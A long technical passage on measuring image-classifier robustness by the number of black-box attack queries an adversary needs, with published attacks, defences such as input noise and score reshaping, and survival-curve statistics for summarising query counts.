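The classifier is the same in every row. The ranking of the adversaries also changes from column to column. Solving for the weights takes ten times as many queries as hill climbing when the threshold is 6 standard deviations up, but fewer than hill climbing when it is 80 up. So even a supplier who wanted to test with the best available program would have to know the threshold first.

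An adversary attacking a deep network can also use queries both to learn the model and to move towards the target. It cannot solve for the network with $d+1$ queries in this way, however, because deep networks are not linear.

### Working from labels alone

When the service returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the reply, so a program that starts from the original photograph gets no feedback on which changes help. Most label-based attacks therefore start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the photograph while keeping the label wrong.

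The Boundary Attack, an early example, takes random steps and rejects any that make the label correct again. HopSkipJump is more methodical. Each round has these steps:

1. A binary search of about ten queries, along the line from the wrongly labelled picture to the photograph, finds a point on the boundary between the two labels.
2. The program sends $m$ slightly disturbed copies of the boundary point $x_b$ and averages the disturbances, counting each one positively if the label came back wrong and negatively if it came back right:

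$$\hat v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi(x_b + \delta u_k)\,u_k, \qquad \phi = \pm 1.$$

3. The average points roughly away from the correct label's territory. The program moves in that direction, shortening its step until the label is wrong, and goes back to the binary search.

With a hundred disturbed copies and, say, three queries for the step, a round takes about 113 queries, nearly all of them used to find the direction. Thirty such rounds would take about 3,400 queries.

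Other attacks use more queries to locate the boundary. An attack called OPT measures the distance to the boundary along each direction it tries, and every measurement needs its own binary search. Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether the boundary is now closer or further away, which takes a single query. Wang, Zuo and colleagues still identify the exact search for the boundary as the step that makes label-based attacks need so many queries.

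The count also means something slightly different here. The run starts from a picture that already counts as an error, so the tester counts the queries until the picture comes within $\epsilon$ of the photograph, and a smaller $\epsilon$ gives a higher count. The method doesn't suit the noise-to-class count at all, because a targeted attack naturally starts from a real picture of the target class. If the classifier recognises that picture confidently enough, the noise-to-class run ends after one query.

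*RoBIC* compared four label-based attacks on one EfficientNet, an image classifier, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. SurFree and RayS had stopped improving by 3,000 queries, while QEBA and GeoDA were still finding smaller alterations after 5,000. SurFree ended with much smaller alterations than RayS, so the benchmark uses only SurFree. The comparison favors SurFree, because *RoBIC* and SurFree both measure the average size of an alteration, while RayS is designed to reduce the largest change to any one value. Three of the four people who wrote *RoBIC* had also designed SurFree.

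### Help from a surrogate model

An adversary can do much of its work before the first query if it has a surrogate, a model that performs the same task as the target. It has white-box access to the surrogate, so it can use the surrogate's true gradients to compute an adversarial example, then send that example to the target. If the target misclassifies it in the same way, the attack's query count is 1.

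How often an attack succeeds on its first query depends heavily on the method. BlackboxBench, a public benchmark of black-box attacks, lists success rates for attacks that make their altered pictures without querying the target. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, against the network WRN-28-10, the rates range from 29.9% to 98%. A tester using the strongest method would record a count of 1 for nearly every picture. Against a version of WRN-28-10 trained on adversarial examples, however, no method in the same set succeeded more than 5.1% of the time.

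If the first guess fails, the surrogate can still guide the search. PRGF, a score-based attack, tilts the random directions of the NES method towards the surrogate's gradient. According to the formula for the cosine, an estimate with a cosine of 0.3 on a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 300 random directions, or 600 queries. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's provides the same information without any queries. Another attack, BASES, uses a collection of surrogates and computes adversarial examples that fool a weighted mixture of them. It uses the target's replies only to adjust the weights, so it searches over one number per surrogate instead of 150,528 brightness values.

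*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) shows the effect on Sign Flip Attack, an existing label-based program. The target was ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and changes to the pictures were limited to 16 on the 255-point brightness scale. The attack needed 10,522 queries on average from its usual start, but 2,350 when it started from an alteration prepared with the help of CLIP. With the CLIP start, half of the pictures took no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

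*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports lower figures for a surrogate-based attack, which made DenseNet-169, another ImageNet classifier, predict a chosen class for 93.71% of pictures with an average of 2.12 queries. Against DeiT-Base, a different kind of network, the same attack succeeded on 64.05% of pictures with an average of 60.26 queries. These results come from the attack's inventors, who also report a success rate below 13% for a rival attack, MCG, on the targeted ImageNet task against networks like DenseNet-169. MCG does very well in a larger comparison, described below, that one of its own inventors helped to run. The gap may come from differences in the surrogates, the budgets or the choice of target classes.

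*TransferBench* gives a general reason to distrust such results. It tested attacks that use several surrogates in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, varying the pairing of surrogate and target and including targets trained to resist attack. The attacks did much worse in the harder settings than earlier evaluations had suggested, and refining them with queries to the target helped little or not at all. If that holds widely, surrogates give very low query counts when they resemble the target but help little otherwise.

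A supplier who publishes a score obtained with a surrogate would have to publish the surrogate too, because the query count depends on it. *RobustBlack* (2024) separates surrogate-based attacks from "pure" query attacks such as Square Attack, which use no surrogate. Pure attacks are weaker, but tests that use them are easier to reproduce.

### Training a generator

The adversary in the 2019 proposal is a generator that has to learn to produce pictures that score highly for class $i$. Canim and colleagues describe the robustness score as the number of examples the generator has to produce before one reaches the threshold. The supplier would release the generator's architecture, which is the layout of the network without trained weights. The most natural reading is that the client trains the generator from scratch and that every picture it produces during training counts as a query.

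They don't quite say so, however, and the other reading gives very different numbers. Once trained, a good generator should produce a winning picture at the first attempt, so if training queries are left out, the count is about 1 for each class that the generator can master. If they are included, a generator that trains for 1,000 rounds on batches of 64 pictures sends 64,000 queries. Even that assumes that it can learn from the replies alone. The usual way of training a generator passes gradients back through the classifier, and a client with black-box access would have to estimate them with extra queries or get them from a surrogate.

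An adversary without a suitable surrogate can use queries to train one. It sends the target many inputs and trains the surrogate to give the same replies, a method called model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviewed published work on this method and found that most attacks used up to 50,000 queries. Attacks that generated artificial images because they had no real ones usually needed millions.

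Suppose an adversary uses 50,000 queries to build a surrogate and then needs 2 more for each run. A tester could accurately give this attack any of three scores. If the tester counts only the queries made during each run, the score is 2. If the tester also divides the surrogate's queries among 1,000 runs, say 100 for each of ten classes, the score is 52. If there is only one run, the score is 50,002.

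An adversary's average query count depends on whether it keeps information from one run to the next. The adversary that solves for the weights of a logistic classifier uses 3,074 queries in its first run and 1 in each later run, so its average over a hundred runs is about 32. If the tester wipes its memory between runs, the average is 3,074. MCG, a surrogate-guided attack, keeps adjusting its surrogate using results from earlier attacks, so its counts should depend on how many pictures it has already attacked. The 2019 definition averages over independent starting inputs, but the runs are not independent if the rules let the adversary keep information between them.

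### Many attacks on the same models

Comparing attacks across papers is hard because each team picks its own images, budgets and settings. *RoBIC* notes that an attack has many parameters that strongly affect its power, and that papers rarely specify them. For *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) rewrote a large collection of attacks in a common framework and ran them under the same conditions. The collection includes 29 query-based attacks, of which 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. The comparison covers 1,618 evaluations, each testing one attack on one model under one set of conditions.

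Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each class. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for an untargeted run and 100,000 for a targeted run, because most targeted attacks would not have fooled the classifier even once with 10,000. They used the settings that each attack's inventors recommended and, where there were none, looked for reasonable ones. They compared the attacks by success rate and by average query number (AQN), which is the mean number of queries over successful runs only.

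Attacks guided by surrogates performed best. Among label-based attacks, CISA had both the highest success rate and the lowest AQN on ResNet-50. It creates an initial adversarial example with a surrogate, then uses the target's outputs to shrink the alteration. MCG led the score-based attacks, with PRGF close behind. Among attacks that used no surrogate, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. The ranking barely changed when Zheng and colleagues drew five new sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't seem to depend on which images were chosen.

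The attacks also differed widely when the target had a defence. In targeted attacks on defended versions of ResNet-50, score-based programs took from a few thousand queries to 30,000–40,000. Label-based programs differed even more in whether they succeeded at all. RayS and Sign Flip Attack fooled the classifier on more than 70% of pictures under every defence tested, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every picture. A supplier who tested only with Sign-OPT could truthfully have reported that no run succeeded within 100,000 queries.

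The perturbation limit can hide or exaggerate such differences. With a limit of 1 on the 255-point scale, no score-based attack fooled ResNet-50 on more than 31% of pictures. With a limit of 32, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. A tester who used the limit of 32 and looked only at success rates would have seen almost no difference between Square Attack and MCG.

These comparisons cover only small alterations to photographs. Nobody has run the same 29 programs starting from noise and stopping at a confidence threshold. The ranking might well be different there, because a surrogate's gradient is most useful where the surrogate and the target have learned similar things, and neither has learned anything in particular about noise.

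### How far the counts have fallen

The thousandfold fall in label-based query counts described earlier took roughly three years, from the Boundary Attack through HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA to SurFree and RayS. The figures in *RoBIC* come from separate papers that measure alterations differently, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude, but the fall is large enough to tolerate considerable error. Score-based attacks improved more unevenly. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, most methods before 2022 either succeeded more often or needed fewer queries, and only those that combined queries with surrogate models improved on both measures.

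New attacks keep appearing, each reported to need fewer queries than earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) describes an attack that learns by trial and error where to alter a picture. It reached a 100% success rate with at most 3,500 queries, while competing attacks were allowed 10,000. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that covers about 1% or 2% of the picture with simple shapes, and reports that it needs fewer queries than two rival attacks on ResNet-50. However, the paper counts rounds of evaluating candidates, and a round equals one query only if the program sends a single picture in it. A supplier would need to establish how many pictures are sent per round before using such an attack as a benchmark.

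Not every improvement to an attack carries over to the metric. An attack that covers 2% of a photograph with opaque shapes solves a different problem from one that changes every value slightly, and neither starts from noise. Still, apart from sampling error, any measured average is an upper limit on the queries the best possible adversary would need for the same task, so better attacks can only lower it. When a better starting point lowered the average for Sign Flip Attack, ResNet-50 had not become easier to fool, because the old average depended on both ResNet-50 and the particular version of the attack.

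A published count therefore needs to come with the name of the attack program, its settings, any surrogate it uses, and a rule on whether it may use information from earlier runs. A client can then check the supplier's number by repeating the test with the same program. To find out how many queries an attacker would need today, the client would have to run the best program now available, and would probably get a lower number.

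## What the classifier sends back

A supplier can raise a query count without retraining the classifier by changing the service's replies. It can round the probabilities, leave them out, add noise to them, or distort them. The classifier's labels stay the same, or nearly the same, but the search program gets less information from each query. Changing the temperature had a mild version of this effect. The methods below have a stronger effect, and their designers mostly intended them as defences.

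### Rounding or leaving out the probabilities

Suppose a service rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. In the cheetah example at the start, brightening a patch raised the probability from 0.002 to 0.003, and the program kept the change. With rounding, both replies would be 0.00. With two classes at temperature 1, the reply stays at 0.00 until the target's margin rises above about −5.3, so a run that starts below that gets no guidance. Near a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.02 in the margin moves the probability by about 0.005, which changes the rounded reply about half the time.

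Rounding the scores is a weak defence, though, because an attack can take larger steps or let several small ones accumulate. It can also look for an input at which the rounded score switches from 0.12 to 0.13. That switch works like a boundary between two labels, so the methods of label-based attacks apply. The attack can locate the switch by binary search, then query perturbed copies of the input and combine the replies to estimate which direction raises the score.

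Leaving out the probabilities has a much larger effect. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a label-based attack called RamBo and the score-based Square Attack on the same undefended CIFAR-10 network, which classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly. Each attack had 2,500 queries per picture. The limit applied to the $\ell_2$ norm of the alterations, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A limit of 1.5 would allow an attack to change every value by about 7 on the 255-point scale.

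| $\ell_2$ limit | Still correct under RamBo (labels only) | Still correct under Square Attack (scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% |

At a limit of 1.5, the network looks almost invulnerable in one column and highly vulnerable in the other, even though its errors are in the same places in both. The results differ because RamBo hadn't got close enough to the photographs by query 2,500. A larger budget would presumably narrow the gap.

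A label-only service also gives its honest customers less information. Chen and colleagues argue that services have to report confidence, because users need to know when an answer is likely to be wrong.

### Noise in the replies

A service can keep its probabilities and add a little random noise to each one, after it has chosen the label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $s = 0.02$ and one step of the search changes the score by $\Delta = 0.01$. The adversary can send each picture $n$ times and average the replies. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, so for the change to stand out by $z$ standard errors the adversary needs

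$$n = 2z^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

repeats of each picture. With $z = 2$ this is 2 × 2² × (0.02/0.01)² = 32. A program that used one query per new picture now uses 32, so the count rises about 32-fold, and no decision boundary has moved. Doubling the noise would quadruple the cost again.

But the factor of 32 applies to a careful adversary. A sloppier one could accept some wrong turns. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, give the chance that noise reverses a comparison between two single replies:

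$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under the bell curve. Here the chance is 36%, so the program still gets the order right 64% of the time. If helpful and harmful changes are equally common and equally large, it advances by 0.14 of a step per comparison on average, compared with 0.5 of a step without noise. Each comparison now takes two queries, because the program has to check its current best picture again in case the earlier high reply was luck. Overall it needs about seven times as many queries as before, not 32.

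Noise can also end a run too early. A picture with a true probability of 0.86 gets a reply of at least 0.9 about once in 44 queries. An adversary that keeps resending it has an even chance of appearing to reach the 0.9 threshold within about 30 queries. A supplier who adds noise therefore has to say whether one lucky reply counts as success or the average of several must reach the threshold.

### Noise in the input

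Random Noise Defense (RND) adds the noise before classification instead. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to every incoming picture and return the classifier's output for the noisy picture. The defense's effect depends on the ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$, the size of the changes the attacker makes to the picture. For attacks that estimate gradients, they prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. When the ratio is large, doubling the noise roughly quadruples the bound, as it quadrupled the number of repeats above.

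The adversary can respond with larger nudges. When $\nu$ and $\mu$ were both 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues say that earlier studies overestimated how well small noise protects a classifier because they ignored this response. One of those studies, *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), reported that a small amount of noise was enough to neutralize most query-based attacks. However, large nudges make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

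In their main comparison, Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and chose the nudge size and number of repeats that suited each attack best. On a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.02, the results were:

| Attack | Mean count, no defence | Runs that failed | Mean count, RND | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 466 | 1% | 843 | 5% |
| Square Attack | 137 | 2% | 762 | 11.6% |
| Bandits | 210 | 3% | 273 | 47.8% |
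| SimBA | 457 | 4% | 2,113 | 54.9% |

The mean query counts include only successful runs. For Bandits, the mean rose by less than a third while nearly half of the runs failed, so the count alone leaves out most of the effect. With SimBA on ImageNet, the mean fell from 1,235 to 825 while the failure rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%.

Averaging repeated replies helps the adversary against RND. In a separate test with NES on CIFAR-10, going from one to ten repeats, with ten times the budget, reduced failures from 48.4% to 34.2% but raised the mean query count from 1,448 to 5,763. For Square Attack, ten repeats reduced failures from 30.1% to 12.1% and the mean count from 380 to 223, even without a larger budget. However, averaging can't completely undo noise added to the input. The average converges on the mean score of many slightly disturbed pictures, rather than on the true score as it would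 with output noise, so the adversary ends up optimizing a smoothed version of the true score.

Input noise also changes some of the classifier's decisions. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. A related defence adds the noise to the network's hidden layers. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues report in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) that it resists label-based attacks as well as score-based ones.

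### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), changes the reported scores so that a search program following them moves away from its goal. This does not require randomness.

The simplest version divides the margin between the top two logits into intervals of width 6 and reverses the direction within each one. If $c$ is the middle of the interval and $m$ the true margin, the service reports a margin of $2c - m$. Suppose an attack on a photograph has brought the true margin down to 5, in the interval from 0 to 6. The service reports 1. If the next change lowers the true margin to 4, the reported margin rises to 2 and the attack discards a useful change. If the change instead raises the true margin to 5.5, the reported margin falls to 0.5 and the attack keeps it. The attack gets stuck just below 6, at the end of the interval furthest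 from an error. The reversal never changes the margin's sign, so the label stays the same.

AAA also adjusts the logits to bring the top probability close to a calibrated value. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.52 to 2.46 percentage points. Honest clients therefore get better probabilities than before, and a tester who checked only the calibration would find nothing wrong. (With two classes the margin fixes the probability, so a service would have to compromise between the two aims.)

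Under Square Attack with a limit of 8 on the 255-point scale, the undefended network classified 0.09% of pictures correctly after 2,500 queries. Accuracy was 49.15% with RND, 67.44% with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and 80.59% with AAA. QueryNet, an attack that trains surrogates on the target's replies, reduced accuracy with AAA to 49.63%.

An adversary that suspects a reversal can search in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy with the simple version of AAA fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then replaced the straight reversals with a sine curve, so that the reported margin rises in some places and falls in others. This appeared to solve the problem, since accuracy was 78.34% under the ordinary attack and no lower than 76.41% under the two adapted attacks.

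AAA didn't hold up against the alternating search in *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026). The program searches for lower reported margins until it stops making progress, then for higher ones until it gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. It doesn't need AAA's formula to do this. In the simple version of AAA, searching for higher reported margins takes the program to the bottom of an interval, and searching for lower ones lets it accept the sudden drop into the next. Against the sine version on ImageNet, the alternating search reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

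Fu and colleagues' replacement splits each interval into narrow strips. An improvement for the adversary lowers the reported margin in one strip and raises it in the next, and the program can't determine which kind of strip it is in. They report that this defence beats AAA and RND on ImageNet under the worst adaptive attack they tried. Since AAA's sine curve also survived its designers' adaptive attacks, an independent test would be stronger evidence.

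### Comparing the defences by query count

Zheng and colleagues tested three defenses, adversarial training, RND and AAA, in the targeted attacks on ResNet-50 described earlier. RND mainly raised the number of queries, and the attacks succeeded about as often as on the undefended network or slightly less. Adversarial training made the attacks succeed much less often, but the successful ones needed about as many queries as on the undefended network. AAA, which they tested only against score-based attacks, cut the success rate markedly even at small numbers of queries.

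This makes it hard to judge robustness from a query count. A supplier who published the mean query count over successful runs would give RND a high score and adversarial training about the same score as no defence, even though only adversarial training changes the classifier's decisions around the photographs.

The *RobPI* results show what can go wrong when the query budget is small. The defence is for private inference, in which a client sends encrypted data and the server classifies it without decrypting it. Input noise tends to fade as it passes through the kind of network this requires, so Xue and colleagues add noise to the output logits, and train the network with noise to keep it accurate. They claim the defence reduces attack success by about 91.9% and forces attackers to make more than ten times as many queries.

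The first figure is the share of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that failed within 300 queries, which was 91.9%. That is well above the 39.2% for RND but much closer to the 86.2% for adversarial training. The published measurements don't support the second figure. In the same test, attacks used an average of 301.1 queries against RND, 299.7 against the new defence, and about 300 against every other defence. These averages simply reflect the 300-query cap, so they can't show whether an attack would eventually have needed 400 queries or 40,000.

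The 300-query cap also affects their test of averaging. With three repeats of each picture, the share of failed attacks fell to 83.5%, but with five it was back at 92.0%. Five repeats leave only 60 changes to try, so the adversary can measure each change more accurately but can't try enough of them. Xue and colleagues then gave the noise a non-zero mean, and the three-repeat attack's failure rate rose to 90.7%. It isn't obvious why this should work, since a constant shift cancels out when the adversary compares two replies.

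### Refusing similar queries

A service can also detect a search by comparing each new query with a record of recent ones, which is called stateful detection. Each query in a search is a small alteration of an earlier one, so these queries resemble each other far more than ordinary customers' queries do. If an account sends too many near-duplicates, the service can refuse to answer or suspend the account.

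The defender has to decide how similar is too similar and how long to keep the record. A strict rule would catch honest customers, such as a shop sending successive frames from a security camera. A long record takes a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to search, as Qin and colleagues point out.

Attack detection makes a published query count harder to interpret and to check. If a service refuses to answer after 50 similar queries, every run that hasn't succeeded by then is censored at 50, however robust the classifier is. A client who checks the supplier's score also behaves exactly like an attacker, so the service would cut the test short. The supplier could exempt registered testers, but then the count would describe a service without detection, which isn't what attackers face. Publishing the count with detection switched off and describing the detection rule separately would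 be more informative.

### Gradient masking

Researchers had a similar dispute earlier over white-box attacks. Some defences made a network's gradients useless for finding its errors without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. As Fu and colleagues recall, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke many of these defences with adaptive attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Testing a defence against an adversary who knows how it works has since become standard advice, including in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues.

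Noise and reshaped scores both hide the classifier's weakness without removing it. Chen and colleagues concede much of this. AAA doesn't improve robustness against white-box attacks, and they say it could inflate the result of AutoAttack, a standard set of tests, "in an undesirable manner". It also doesn't stop label-based attacks or adversarial examples made on a surrogate model.

They reply that a real attacker on a commercial service sees only the classifier's responses, not its gradients. If the attacker has to send 32 times as many queries, and queries cost money or attract attention, the service is safer in practice, even if an attacker who had the gradients could still get past the classifier.

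The reply is sound if the attacker can only work from the classifier's outputs. The weights must stay secret, no surrogate may closely resemble the target, and the label alone must not be enough for a practical attack. The reply also applies only to present attack programs, as what happened to AAA's sine curve shows. If any of these conditions fails, the objectors are right about the security of the service too. They are right in every case about what the count implies about the classifier, because the extra protection disappears if the supplier removes the noise or sells the same network for use on a phone.

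For the 2019 proposal, the second kind of claim matters most, because the published score is supposed to tell a client about the quality of the supplier's model. Three control tests can help to separate a hidden weakness from a repaired one. The tester runs each on the classifier with and without the change:

| Change | Score-based attack | Label-based attack | Examples from a surrogate | White-box attack on the bare network |
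|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded or reshaped scores | harder | same | same | same |
| Noise added to scores after the label is chosen | harder | same | same | same |
| Adversarial training | harder | harder | harder | harder |

RND doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because it disturbs the label as well as the scores. Zheng and colleagues found that label-based attacks also needed more queries against it. Only a white-box attack with the noise switched off would show that the underlying network hadn't changed.

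Each test can mislead if the tester runs it carelessly. The white-box attack has to use the original logits, since reshaped ones could mislead it too. The label-based attack needs a large query budget. With 2,500 queries and a limit of 1.5, an undefended network would have passed a test using RamBo. The surrogate has to suit the target. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way, but poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. A tester who used only an ordinary surrogate would therefore overestimate the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier.

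A client can run two of these tests without the supplier's help, one by ignoring the probabilities in the replies and the other by sending pictures prepared on a surrogate model. The white-box test needs access to the network itself, so the supplier would have to run it or let an auditor do so.

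## Turning many counts into one score

Testing one class gives one result per run, which is either a query count or a record that the run used up its budget without success. A supplier who wants to publish a single figure has to combine the two kinds, but the most common average leaves out the unsuccessful runs.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Zheng and colleagues report the average query number (AQN), the median query number and the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR is the share of runs that succeed within the budget, counting only pictures that the classifier originally got right. The AQN and the median cover only the successful runs. These figures work for rating attacks, because readers see all three together and a better attack should have a higher ASR and lower counts, but they work badly when a supplier picks just one of them to rate a classifier.

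Suppose a tester runs the same program against classifiers A and B, with 100 inputs each and a budget of 10,000 queries per input. The program beats A on 90 inputs, with 500 queries each, and B on only 10 inputs, with 100 queries each. The AQN is 500 for A and 100 for B, so B looks five times weaker, although it resisted the attack on 90 inputs and A resisted on only 10. The median has the same fault because it also covers only the successes. A supplier could lower its score by improving its classifier, because the inputs that used to take the most queries drop out of the average if they become impossible to attack.

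The restricted mean includes every run and counts each censored run as having used the full budget. It is (90 × 500 + 10 × 10,000)/100 = 1,450 for A and (10 × 100 + 90 × 10,000)/100 = 9,010 for B, so B ranks higher.

Zheng and colleagues use another correction when they compare the hardness of five ImageNet networks. They divide the AQN by the ASR, so that a low success rate raises the score. This gives 500/0.9 = 556 for A and 100/0.1 = 1,000 for B, again with B ahead. If no run succeeds, they treat the ratio as infinite. But the ratio and the restricted mean can disagree, as they do for a third classifier, C, which the program beats on 50 inputs with 100 queries each:

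| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the attack succeeds | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| AQN | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Restricted mean | 1,450 | 9,010 | 5,050 |
| AQN divided by ASR | 556 | 1,000 | 200 |
| All queries divided by successes | 1,611 | 90,100 | 10,100 |

By the ratio, C is the easiest of the three to attack, although half its inputs survived 10,000 queries and only a tenth of A's did. That ranking is right for an attacker who knows to give up on each of C's inputs after 100 queries. This attacker uses 10,000 queries on the 100 inputs and gets 50 successes, or 200 queries per success, which equals the ratio. An attacker who always continues to the budget uses 10,100 queries per success. The ratio therefore suits an attacker who will take any success and knows when to quit, at least when all the successes take about equally long. For a client who cares how long a typical input holds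 out, the restricted mean is more suitable.

The median can also cover all runs, including censored ones. This median is 500 for A and more than 10,000 for B, and it requires no assumption about what would have happened after the budget ran out.

A tester also has to decide how to handle inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. In one chart, Zheng and colleagues gave such pictures a count of 0 under score-based attacks. If zeros like these were averaged in, a classifier that mislabels a fifth of ordinary photographs would lose a fifth of its score before the attack began. The client would learn more from separate scores for accuracy and robustness.

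### The survival curve

The restricted mean depends on the budget. With a budget of 1,000 queries, A's would be 550. With 100,000, it would be 10,450 if the ten stubborn inputs never gave way. The tester can avoid choosing one budget by publishing a survival curve, which gives the share of runs still unsuccessful after $q$ queries:

$$S(q) = \Pr(T > q).$$

The curve starts at 1 and can only fall. It also contains the restricted mean. A run that succeeds on its third query is still unsuccessful after 0, 1 and 2 queries, which makes three values of $q$. In general, a run's count, capped at the budget, equals the number of values from 0 to $B-1$ at which the run hasn't yet succeeded. Averaging over runs gives

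$$\mathbb{E}[\min(T, B)] = \sum_{q=0}^{B-1} S(q),$$

so the restricted mean is the area under the curve up to the budget. For A, the curve is 1 at the first 500 values of $q$ and 0.1 at the other 9,500, and the sum is 500 + 950 = 1,450, as before.

The curves for A and B cross. After 200 queries, A has lost no inputs and B has lost 10%. After 500, A has lost 90% and B still 10%. With a budget of 200, the restricted means are 200 for A and 190 for B, so B looks slightly weaker. B scores lower than A at every budget between 100 and 550 queries and higher at every larger one. The supplier of A could therefore publish an accurate score at a budget of 500 that is higher than B's.

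Two classifiers with the same score can suit different clients. Suppose that half the runs against one classifier succeed at query 10 and the other half never do, while every run against the other classifier succeeds at query 5,005. With a budget of 10,000, both have a restricted mean of 5,005. A service that closes an account after 100 similar queries would be much safer with the second classifier, since attackers would lose their accounts before fooling it. If attackers can send 6,000 queries per input, the first is better.

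Zheng and colleagues plot the success rate against the number of queries, which is the survival curve upside down. In their untargeted tests on ResNet-50, nearly every score-based attack ended with a high success rate, so the final rates barely distinguish the attacks. But MCG and PRGF reached high rates in relatively few queries, while AdvFlow needed a great many queries per image before its success rate rose sharply.

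If every run has the same budget, the tester can read the curve straight off the results. It takes more care when runs stop at different points, perhaps because the service suspends some accounts. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs succeed by query 1,000, the service then cuts off 40 at query 2,000, and 10 of the remaining 40 succeed by query 5,000. Treating the suspended runs as if they had held out to the end would put the survival at 70%, and throwing them away would put it at 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, multiplies the survival rates of the runs that were still going at each stage:

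$$\hat S(q) = \prod_{t \le q}\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{n_t}\right)$$

where $d_t$ runs succeed at query $t$ out of the $n_t$ that get that far. Here it gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The estimate is fair only if the suspended runs were no closer to success than the others, which is doubtful when the service suspends accounts because their queries look like an attack.

### Fitting a curve to attack times

Engineers and doctors have long used survival analysis to study how long machines and patients last. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) applied it to attacks on image classifiers in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. They ran six attacks, three of which used the network's gradients, on ResNet networks of five depths, from 18 to 152 layers, using three datasets of small images. Their expected survival time is the area under $S$ up to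 the latest observed time, which is the restricted mean again, but measured in seconds instead of queries.

They then fitted formulas to the curve, so that they could estimate what each feature of the classifier or the attack did to survival. In an accelerated failure time model, a feature stretches or squeezes a baseline curve $S_0$:

$$S(t) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\varphi}\right), \qquad \varphi = e^{\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_p x_p}$$

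Here $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the features, such as the number of layers or the size of the alteration, and fitting the model gives the weights $\theta$. With $\varphi = 2$, the curve takes twice as many queries to reach each level. Noise in the replies can stretch the curve in the same way. If an adversary has to send each picture 32 times, it needs 32 times as many queries to reach each level.

The baseline curve needs a shape, and the main choice is how the hazard changes. The hazard is the chance that the next query succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. For random sampling it stays constant at $p$. Meyers and colleagues got their best overall fit from the Weibull curve,

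$$S_0(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^{1/\sigma}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\sigma = 1$, rises if $\sigma$ is smaller and falls if it is larger. On CIFAR-10, the failure probabilities that the Weibull curve predicted were off by 0.02 on average, both for the results used in the fit and for results held back as a check. The constant-hazard curve was off by 0.04 on the first set and 0.19 on the second.

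Choosing a formula with the wrong shape causes the largest errors when the curve is extended beyond the data. A constant hazard fitted to classifier A above gives a mean of 1,611 queries and implies that 0.2% of inputs would survive 10,000 queries, when 10% did. Formulas that represent a defence by stretching the curve also don't fit every defence. Adversarial training made more attacks fail without slowing the successful ones, so the curve levels off at a greater height instead of stretching. These formulas can't match that because they all eventually fall to zero.

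The study found that deeper networks survived longer, but Meyers and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the networks taking longer to answer, which slows any attack that needs a fixed number of answers. A score in seconds would therefore reward a supplier for a slow server. A query count avoids this problem, but it leaves out the computing that an adversary does on its own machines, which may be most of the work in a surrogate-based attack.

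Their timings are cruder than the formulas suggest. They timed a batch of pictures and divided by the number in the batch, which hides differences between easy and hard pictures. They also left out adversarial training because it takes so long. The finding about slowness still holds despite both problems because it concerns whole networks, but the fitted curves are weak evidence about how counts vary from input to input.

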